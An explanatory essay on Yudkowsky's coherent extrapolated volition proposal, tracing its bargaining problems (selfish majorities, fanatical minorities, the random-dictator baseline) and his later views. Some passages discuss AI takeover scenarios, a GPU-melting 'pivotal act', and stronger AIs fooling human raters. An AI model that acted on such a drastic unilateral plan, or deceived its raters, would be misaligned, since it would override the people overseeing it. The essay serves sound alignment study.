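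The 2004 essay imagines an objector who thinks other people are rotten and that extrapolating them won't help. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who recoils from a vile future already has a standard for judging it, and the AI would extrapolate the part of that person that recoils. This helps only if most people have such a part. He guesses that a majority in every culture do, but he calls his intuition worthless as evidence, since ordinary people seldom get into the history books.

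He then supposes that he is wrong, and that only 20% of people are nice or would become nice after extrapolation. That would be enough to account for all the famous acts of kindness that people like to retell. The other 80% would be something like Frankfurt's wantons, with no better self that they wished they were. They wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, because ordinary selfishness would prevent it. But they might:

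- let anyone who owns a computer do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them;
- rewrite the initial dynamic so that it ignores the 20%;
- make sure that the 20% grow up selfish too.

The rule about computers costs the 80% nothing. It distresses the 20%, but the victims don't exist yet, so they have no vote.

A strong minority can sometimes counter a mild majority, but that might not be enough here. Suppose opposition counts double, as it did with the invented weights in the case of the small languages. If the 20% care very strongly (0.9), the 80% care mildly (0.2), and both are clear about what they want, a ban on torturing created minds has a weight of 18 in favour and 32 against, so the AI doesn't impose one. A guaranteed freedom to torture them has 16 in favour and 36 against, so the AI doesn't impose that either. People with computers can therefore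 still torture the minds they create.

Yudkowsky wrote that the 80% doing this was "a real possibility". He still refused to add a rule against it to the design, partly because such a rule might forbid something that made more sense than he realized. Extrapolation might also reach a kinder humankind without help, in which case programmers who had interfered would have "made a mockery of humanity's self-determination" for nothing.

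### Who can see an inalienable right

The possibility of the 80% winning also bothered Christian Rovner, the libertarian reader. Yudkowsky thought this was because Rovner believed some things are wrong whatever anybody thinks of them, and the AI would be putting those things to a vote.

But an AI would have to find out which rights are inalienable, and Yudkowsky argued that it could look only in the minds of people who perceive them. If most people's extrapolated minds didn't perceive any, the majority might win. Rovner answered that he didn't see how this followed, and he had a point. If only a few people in a building can smell gas, nobody should hold a vote on whether there is a leak. But a gas meter can show that those few people are right, and no instrument can do the same for rights, so the programmers would have to decide whose perception to trust.

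Yudkowsky thought that writing a bill of rights into the initial dynamic would amount to taking over the world, an objection he imagined al-Qaeda programmers making to him. He expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He did not object to permanent rights as such. He guessed that the initial dynamic's successor would have a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound every later system even if people changed their minds. He also predicted that most people would then say that the first version should never have left those rights to a vote.

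In another answer, however, Yudkowsky says there are things he would refuse to help people get even if their volitions agreed on them, and that he thinks an AI should refuse too. He adds that this is only one person's opinion. The AI's refusal would give no protection against the 80% if it came from people's extrapolated wishes, and a refusal that came from the programmers instead would be a short bill of rights.

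### Three stages and two votes

In Arbital's harder version of the case, 90% of people are selfish under any reasonable extrapolation. They want rights for themselves and the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them. Their enjoyment of being "God-Emperors" would outweigh even strong objections from a minority. The people who paid for the AI, built it or chose not to oppose it are all in the other 10%.

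The builders' usual reasons for giving everyone an equal say then no longer apply. Being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The 90% can't withdraw their support, because they never gave any. The builders also can't claim to be deferring to a wiser process, since by their own standards it isn't wiser.

They could seize control of the AI, or look at the result and change it. Yudkowsky suggests a procedure that avoids both:

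1. The AI extrapolates everyone, as in the original proposal.
2. It extrapolates the contributors to the project separately, and this extrapolation votes yes or no on the result. It can't amend anything. If the answer is yes, the AI goes ahead.
3. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out whatever in people would act without consulting others or caring about their welfare if it had unchecked power.
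4. The contributors' extrapolation votes on this fallback. If the answer is yes, the AI runs it.
5. If the answer is no again, the AI shuts down safely. The builders rethink, or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

The contributors' votes are weighted by their contributions. Yudkowsky suggests considering what each person did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. The last measure would help a poor donor who gave everything.

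The extrapolated voters are less likely than a living judge to reject a good future just because it would shock people today. The builders also don't have to look at the future themselves, which removes the temptation to adjust it.

Yudkowsky thinks the fallback has a kind of "poetic justice". If it is all right to act unilaterally, the builders may unilaterally remove the parts of people that would do so. In his example, Alice demands that the builders altruistically include the version of her that would act against them if it had power. They can answer that they will try including it first, but that she can't complain if this goes badly and they switch to the fallback.

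This answers Alice if she thinks the powerful may do whatever they want. It doesn't answer someone who thinks he counts as a person but created minds don't. He can own such minds and still object when the builders ignore his wishes, without contradicting himself. A slaveholder in 1800 would have argued in much the same way.

### Voting without strategy

At each stage, Arbital has the AI delete certain strategic thoughts from the people it is extrapolating.

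When the AI extrapolates everyone's volition, it removes any worry about the contributors' vote. If the 90% knew about the vote, they might ask for the worst future that the contributors would still accept, such as one with slavery but no torture. The contributors would then have changed the future without voting on anything, even though their vote was meant only for stopping the AI. Arbital calls this a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory, in which an agent can take into account how others respond to predictions of its choices. The AI also removes this worry when it works out the fallback.

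The contributors are not allowed to consider whether voting no would get them something better. Yudkowsky wants them to judge only whether the future is "too horrible to be allowed". Suppose, with invented scores, that they rate everyone's future at 6 out of 10 and the fallback at 8, and consider anything below 3 intolerable. If they could take the fallback into account, they would reject the 6 to get the 8, and the AI would drop a large part of humanity's wishes for a modest improvement. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they accept the 6 because it is tolerable.

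The rule removes contributors' hope of a better alternative, but apparently they can still act on their fear of a worse one. If they expected a rival to launch a deadly AI, they might approve a future they found horrible.

The AI would also have to tell strategy apart from other motives. Someone might want to treat created minds better because the contributors would disapprove otherwise. The AI should delete that thought if he is trying to get his plan past the vote, but keep it if he would be ashamed to have them think badly of him, since growing up together is supposed to produce such thoughts.

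### Do the builders get their privilege back?

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal gave everyone an equal vote, but the later procedure gives the contributors a vote that nobody else has.

By one measure, the contributors have little power. They can only bring about one of three results: everyone's future, the fallback or a shutdown. That gives them 1.6 bits of influence, the same as Yudkowsky's three tries. But they have more than an off switch, because the first "no" leads the AI to run a future that leaves out much of what the 90% want. Arbital defends the final shutdown by saying, "Our own power may not be used against us". That is a good reason to refuse to launch an AI you would regret building, but it doesn't by itself justify launching a different one over other people's objections.

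The procedure doesn't check that the contributors are nice. Suppose 90% of people would protect created minds but the contributors would like to own them. The contributors would reject everyone's future because it wouldn't let them own these minds, then reject the fallback for the same reason. The AI would shut down without giving them any slaves, but the same people would then decide what to build next. One fix would be to remove the unilateral parts of the contributors before they vote, as the fallback does for everyone else.

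The fallback may not work in the case it was designed for, either. The 90% might be considerate towards every living human and cruel only to minds they had created. Whether the fallback removes that cruelty depends on who counts as "others". If only living humans count, the fallback gives the same cruel result, and the contributors have to shut the AI down. If created minds count, the programmers have written in their own answer to the question that divides the 10% from the 90%.

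Yudkowsky notes that some of his reasons for leaving mammals out of the extrapolation base would also justify leaving out everyone except the builders. He uses the procedure to answer this too, by having the builders try including everyone and keep a way to back out. They could do the same with mammals, so he falls back on the point that mammals can't protest, which is also true of created minds.

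### A parliament that acts as if it drew lots

The parliament that is supposed to protect minorities began as a way for one person to decide how to act without knowing which moral theory is correct (Bostrom 2009, *Moral uncertainty*). Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what the person should do.

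If the parliament decided by simple majority, a theory with 51% of the delegates would always win and would never need to bargain. The delegates therefore have to act as if the parliament drew lots, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, though it doesn't actually do so. Delegates for a theory with 10% of the seats can then give up their 10% chance on a question they care little about in return for support on one they care about a lot. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, base their preferred version on this kind of "proportional chances voting". *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* called Bostrom's original version under-specified.

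Arbital applied the idea to humanity, with a delegate for each person's extrapolated volition. In bargaining, the baseline is what each side expects if they don't reach a deal, and nobody has a reason to accept less. Here the baseline is a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator. This causes trouble when the delegates represent people instead of theories, because people can be tortured.

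### What one per cent can demand

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg noticed that the lottery rewards people who want to hurt others. A reader of his post suggested that the problem would arise with a cake and five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking people. If each of the other four values having cake at +1 and being spanked at −4, then without a deal each faces a four-fifths chance of cake and a one-fifth chance of a spanking, worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. They would do just as well to let the sadist eat the whole cake in return for leaving them alone.

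Yudkowsky later put the argument into numbers on Arbital. One per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Having nothing is worth 0, so they would give up the whole future to avoid the lottery. In general, if a share *p* of people are malicious and hell is *H* times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline is worth (1 − *p*) − *pH*. The table shows how this value changes with *H* when *p* is 1%.

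| How bad hell is, if heaven is worth 1 | Value of the lottery to the 99% | Most of the future they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 1% would only take everything for themselves) | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 99 | 0 | All of it |
| 100 | −0.01 | All of it, and they would also accept slight harm |

A sufficiently cruel 1% of people can demand the whole future, while a merely greedy 1% can demand about 1% of it, which seems fair.

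The sum depends on several assumptions:

- The 99% all like the same heaven. If each thought a typical other person's heaven was only half as good, the lottery would be worth 0.495 − 1, or about −0.5, and the 1% could demand even more.
- People value the future in proportion to their share of it. Someone who would be nearly as happy with a small, safe life as with a galaxy would lose much less by giving up the galaxy.
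- The malicious people mean it. The sum concerns people who would really choose hell for the others, not people who threaten it to get a better deal.
- They prefer getting the whole future for certain to a 1% chance of creating hell.
- They get all the benefit of the deal. Another bargaining rule might split the benefit, so the table shows the most that the others would concede.

The figure of 100 is also only an illustration. Yudkowsky expects a large number because he thinks the same resources might produce far more misery than happiness. That seems plausible for people as they are now, but less clear for future minds that could feel pleasure as intense as any pain.

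### Fanatics and heretics

Cederborg's own example is worse, because the malicious group wants the punishment itself. A few fanatics think everyone else is a heretic and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible, an outcome he calls Maximum Punishment. The fanatics' delegates would trade their small chance of it for a large chance of a Lesser Punishment. The heretics' delegates have to act as if the parliament decided by drawing lots, so they agree to vote for Lesser Punishment as the best they can get.

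Lesser Punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for a million billion years. In Yudkowsky's sum, if hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. The heretics would then accept a future nine times as bad as heaven is good.

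Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so the result isn't due to a mistake in the extrapolation. He also has the parliament vote just once, on which AI to build next, because separate votes on separate decisions can produce circular preferences.

A defender of the proposal might reply that extrapolation would leave no fanatics, but this would have to hold for almost everybody. Yudkowsky's hope that most people would turn out to be kind allows for a few exceptions. Under the lottery, though, a single fanatic among eight billion people could take everything if hell were about eight billion times as bad as heaven is good.

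The three-stage procedure would probably prevent the worst outcomes. The contributors would presumably vote against Lesser Punishment, and the fallback would then drop the fanatics' cruelty, because acting on it with unchecked power would plainly mean ignoring other people's welfare. A milder result might get through, such as the malicious 1% taking half the universe and hurting nobody, because the contributors might not find that too horrible to allow.

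### Other ways to settle a disagreement

The builders could drop the imaginary lottery and let the parliament decide by majority. Cederborg points out that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it liked to everyone else, which brings back the problem of the selfish 80%. The lottery gives power to small groups that care intensely, which helps vegans protect animals but also helps fanatics.

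Another possible baseline is the world without the AI, with a rule that the AI may not leave anyone worse off than they would be in that world. This would protect the heretics from punishment. But if a fanatic thought an AI that spared heretics was worse than no AI, he could block every plan.

The random dictator was introduced with the parliament. The 2004 rule of coherence handles the fanatics better than either. Almost everyone would strongly oppose being punished, so the AI wouldn't punish them, and 1% would be too few to stop the other 99% from living in peace. But the rule is weak against larger groups, and Yudkowsky had already said that it might not be part of the initial dynamic.

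Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore any preference about a person whose volition it extrapolates, unless the preference shows concern for that person's wellbeing or the person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer threaten anyone, and the AI could disregard Fred's hatred without looking into why he feels it.

Someone would have to decide which preferences are "about" Steve. If Steve hurts people and Fred wants him locked up, Fred's preference is about Steve, who wouldn't approve of it, but it is also about the safety of Steve's victims. The rule also wouldn't help the created minds, since it protects only the people in the extrapolation base. And the programmers would have to write this right in at the start, which Yudkowsky refused to do.

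Cederborg draws the much broader conclusion that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the individuals in it, because billions of other people decide which preferences about Steve the AI adopts. He counts every version of coherent extrapolated volition as an AI of this kind and considers this a decisive reason not to launch one. The argument shows that Steve has no guarantee of safety, but not that things would probably go badly for him, because people's extrapolated wishes might include giving everyone the kind of protection that Cederborg wants.

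In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Cederborg and accepts the narrower objection, agreeing that the problem is more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline. He writes that anyone who wouldn't reliably notice the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV". He adds that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement it anyway, even with a long time to think.

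The note doesn't propose another baseline. Cederborg writes in his Effective Altruism Forum profile that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade, and he takes this as evidence that such goals need much more study before anybody builds an AI to pursue them. Bostrom's post was fourteen years old when the flaw was noticed, but the Arbital article that applied the idea to humanity dates from 2016, about seven years earlier.

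## What Yudkowsky has said about the proposal since 2004

Yudkowsky has warned several times against building his own proposal. In a 2023 note, he doubted that ordinary humans should try to implement coherent extrapolated volition. He was already criticizing the proposal in the 2004 essay.

### 2004: an essay out of date in two days

Yudkowsky began his correction about the first step and the lasting world with "This essay is already obsolete!" He added that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years still matched his thinking by the time he published it. In a calmer note at the top of the essay, he mentions the two days but says the text "isn't too far from the mark". He also said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

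He also doubted that anyone could build it, writing that the technical challenge "may be too hard" and that the problems he was still working on "may be impossible or ill-defined". His fallback, which he called "Applied Theology", was for people to hand their future to a humane god. He disliked this because people would no longer be in charge, but he preferred it to being dead.

Yudkowsky had put some rules in the wrong place in 2004, and he wasn't sure the proposal was possible. He didn't criticize the aim of having an AI act on what people would want. Answering a reader in the same essay, he called a temporary world run by extrapolated volition the best solution he could imagine "at this time".

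### 2008: what "right" means

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts that readers call the Metaethics Sequence. Metaethics is the study of what goodness is, rather than which things are good. In his theory, what is right is what you would judge to be right if your own judgment were extrapolated. Arbital has a later version of the theory.

Yudkowsky wants to keep two ideas from the earlier cases: people can be mistaken about what is right, and the murder pill wouldn't make murder right. Right acts don't carry invisible labels. Such labels would explain both ideas, because your brain could misread a label and a pill could damage your ability to read it. But even if the labels existed, our brains would have no way of perceiving them, and it isn't clear why anyone should care about them.

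Yudkowsky compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. If there are six, no apple is labeled "6", but there are six even when nobody is looking, and you can still miscount them. You get the number by counting the apples. In his theory, you would get the rightness of a possible outcome by a far more complicated procedure. It starts from everything you value now, and it takes in the arguments that might change your mind and your own standards for which arguments are good. Nobody can carry it out in full, so people guess, and they can guess wrong.

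Yudkowsky argues that your present mind fixes which procedure you mean by "right". If you took a pill that made you want to murder, you would start asking a different question, and your answer to it wouldn't tell you anything about the old one. Because the procedure is fixed, a superintelligence could give you moral information. If a trustworthy one told you that you would stop wanting to eat cows after thinking about it for long enough, you would learn something about whether eating cows is right, much as you could learn from it how many grains of sand are on a beach.

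Philosophers would classify the theory as:

- **cognitivist**, because moral statements can be true or false;
- **naturalist**, because nothing outside the natural world makes them true;
- **externalist**, because a mind can be very intelligent and have no motive to do what is right.

Externalism matters most for AI. A machine that wants only paperclips isn't mistaken about morality, and no moral argument would change what it does, because it doesn't care what is moral. Yudkowsky thinks it is dangerous for AI developers to assume that any sufficiently reasonable machine would end up behaving well. If he is right, developers have to choose the machine's goal themselves, which is why he needed a proposal like coherent extrapolated volition.

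The philosopher G. E. Moore argued generally against defining goodness. If "good" just meant "what my extrapolated volition favours", it would be pointless to ask whether what my extrapolated volition favours is good, but the question doesn't seem pointless. Yudkowsky replies that two things can be the same even if seeing that takes a lot of thought. This seems a fair reply, since many mathematical equalities look doubtful until somebody proves them.

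A bigger difficulty is that people may not share a procedure for judging what is right, though everybody counts apples the same way. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that everyone shares one. If Alice says eating meat is wrong and Bob says it is fine, but their procedures differ, each may be correctly answering a different question. They then aren't really disagreeing, though most people who argue about meat think they are. One person's procedure might also give several answers, depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, which doesn't happen when counting apples.

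The theory describes what "wrong" means for one person at a time, so what humanity would agree on could be wrong in your sense of the word, as it would be for the 10% in the case of the selfish majority.

### Around 2016: the ideal goal for a later AI

Yudkowsky and others edited the Arbital restatement, which dates from around 2016. It was last updated on 19 August 2023, the same year as his note about malicious minorities.

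On Arbital, Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim for the proposal than he did in 2004, when he presented it as his attempt not to be a jerk. He calls it the "literally optimal or ideal or normative thing to do" with an autonomous superintelligence, provided you trust yourself to align the AI perfectly with a very complicated goal. He also says that no project should attempt it with its first AI, since nobody should trust themselves that much at the start.

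He gives three reasons for not attempting it first.

1. **The mission is open-ended.** The AI would act on its own over everything, with no point at which the job is done. He expects this to be harder to make safe than an AI with a limited job.
2. **The goal involves recursion.** The AI may rewrite its own way of asking what people want.
3. **The terms depend on values.** Even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to require judgments that nobody knows how to write as code.

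Because of the third problem, the builders would first need an AI that understands what they mean, as with Fred's education. To build that, they would need a system that can learn goals from people, because they would have to teach the AI to follow their meaning instead of writing out rules.

A fault in a lower layer would affect everything above it. If the goal-learning system wrongly learned that knowing more means agreeing with its teachers, the AI above it would still follow its instructions faithfully, but the imagined Fred would come to share the programmers' opinions. The arrangement would also last only until the AI first rewrote itself, and after that the builders might no longer know what they were relying on.

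Yudkowsky allows that the proposal could suit a first attempt if the idea turned out to be formally simpler than it looks and if there were an unusually long time to prepare. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI as broadly capable as people, is 20 years away or less, he thinks a Task AGI is wiser.

### A limited task, then the second AI

A Task AGI carries out limited jobs under human direction. Yudkowsky and his colleagues often use the example of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, though not the molecular level. This would take extremely advanced technology, but the job has a clear end and requires few judgments about how people should live.

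The first real job would be a "pivotal act", one that stops anyone else from destroying the world with a more dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. He says he wouldn't do this and uses the example only to show how drastic the act would have to be. Even in a good scenario, he expected the first few groups with AGI to have between three months and two years to act before too many others caught up.

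Coherent extrapolated volition then has a different role from the one it had in 2004. People could agree in advance that the project will try it next, with its second AI, once the immediate danger is over. In 2017 the institute's strategy also put a "stable period" between the first AI and the second, during which people could improve their judgment and work on the harder problem. The institute warned that anybody who rushed to lock in one idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes, a warning that applies as much to a rushed extrapolation as to a list of commandments.

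This order gives up one of the attractions of the 2004 plan, in which the programmers would have no special power once the AI was running and rival groups might have nothing to fight over. Under the later plan, whoever directs the Task AGI has enormous power until the second AI is ready. Their promise to build the second AI for everybody is only as reliable as whatever holds them to it. Yudkowsky suggests setting up commitments and checks beforehand, but he doesn't say what they would be.

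A participant in a 2022 online discussion made a similar objection. He thought a world in which a few people used an obedient AI to stop everyone else would be highly unstable, and he expected growing AI abilities to help finish the theory of extrapolated volition quickly. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that launching coherent extrapolated volition immediately would take over the world just as much, with less time to decide where to go, and that a project could still move on to it quickly if it turned out to be easy. The reply is good on timing, but it doesn't address the problem of a small group being in charge in the meantime, which an extrapolating AI would avoid if it worked.

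### 2022: written off for a first attempt

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster, Yudkowsky considers coherent extrapolated volition unworkable on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too complicated. An AI that lets people correct it seems less hopeless to him, but he expects that to fail too. He explains his worry about first attempts with an example from neural networks. For decades, people built them with a complicated and fragile function called a sigmoid, until they found that a much simpler one worked far better. He thinks the same is true of making AI safe. Simple methods that work may exist, but nobody has the "Textbook From The Future" that lists them, so people will be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first attempt that matters.

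He was blunter in the 2022 discussion. He called the proposal far harder than the strawberry task and said he had "written it off as a potential option for a baby's first try" at building superintelligence. By "baby" he meant the people now trying to build it. He expected even the strawberry task to be too hard for them, so he saw no room for "luxury targets like CEV".

Another researcher disputed the ranking, arguing that what a given agent wants might have a short mathematical definition. The seemingly simpler instruction "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" would, on this view, be very complex to define because of the word "undesirable". If this were right, Yudkowsky's exception for a formally simpler idea might apply.

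Yudkowsky answered that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need coherent extrapolated volition. He said the hard part is learning people's preferences about situations far beyond those covered in training. The data would be collected while the AI was still weak enough to be safe, and it would come from human raters whom a stronger AI could fool. He judged this much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

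The other researcher still had a point about side effects. An AI that avoids them has to know which changes people would mind, as with the weather and the hurricane, so a limited task doesn't entirely avoid the problem of human values. The better argument for starting with a limited task came from Yudkowsky's colleague, who thought that a rushed extrapolation that was only 95% correct would carry a far larger risk of enormous suffering than a strawberry machine that was 95% correct. The strawberry machine doesn't need detailed models of people or their wishes. It could still kill everyone, but it would be less likely to keep them alive in a world that was nearly what they wanted.

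### 2025: nobody should build it

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, whatever the group intended. By then the institute had shifted its priorities from designing safe AI to governance and public communication.

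The book's argument extends Yudkowsky's 2004 view that the choice of goal makes no difference without the engineering to implement it. It would be the same whether coherent extrapolated volition were a perfect goal or a silly one, so the book's pessimism isn't evidence that he changed his mind about the proposal.

### Did he disavow it?

In another online discussion, a critic wrote that anybody who mentions coherent extrapolated volition should add that its creator almost immediately disavowed it. The critic was remembering a wiki summary, according to which Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete soon after publishing it and his essay had conflated two definitions. Defenders replied that he had only advised against making it the goal of a first superintelligence. The critic then withdrew the word "disavowed".

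The 2004 text partly supports each side. Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete and changed the place of some rules in the design, but he kept the central plan of asking people what should replace the first AI. The wiki summary was right about the conflation, though one defender couldn't see where that claim came from. Yudkowsky writes that he "was conflating the two purposes". These are purposes rather than definitions, and he went on recommending one of them. It would be accurate to say that he revised the proposal at once.

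A quotation in LessWrong's short wiki entry could also mislead. To show that the proposal is very hard to implement, the entry quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". In the essay, he says this only about writing an ordinary program. He did think the proposal was very hard, but his remarks from 2022 are much better evidence of that.

Much of the dispute comes from treating four kinds of doubt as one.

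| What the doubt is about | 2004 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | He moves the coherence and influence rules out of the first design within two days | He rewords the conditions on Arbital, and in 2023 rejects the random dictator as a baseline |
| Feasibility | The problems may be impossible or ill-defined | In 2022 it is out of reach for a first attempt; in 2023 he advises unaided humans against trying |
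| Timing | He intends it for the institute's first AI | From around 2016 he recommends it for a second AI at the earliest |
| Aim | He calls it an attempt not to be a jerk | He calls it the ideal for a perfectly aligned superintelligence |

His doubts about feasibility have grown the most. On Arbital, he warned against trying the proposal too early but said a project that had survived its first AI could go on to it. In the 2023 note, he doubts that ordinary humans could carry it out even after long deliberation, so waiting alone wouldn't be enough. Someone smarter would have to do it, or people would have to become smarter first.

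Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have given up the aim. In the 2022 discussion where he ruled out the proposal for beginners, he also said that there is ultimately a truth about what we want, and called the proposal his "lengthy informal attempt at stating what that even is".

The critic who withdrew the word "disavowed" still objected that extrapolating people in different directions would give different answers. He therefore preferred to say that an AI should follow "human values", because that phrase makes it more obvious how much remains unsolved. The phrase sounds more modest, but it leaves out whose values count and what to do when people are mistaken about them. Yudkowsky's wording answers both questions, which also makes it easier to attack.
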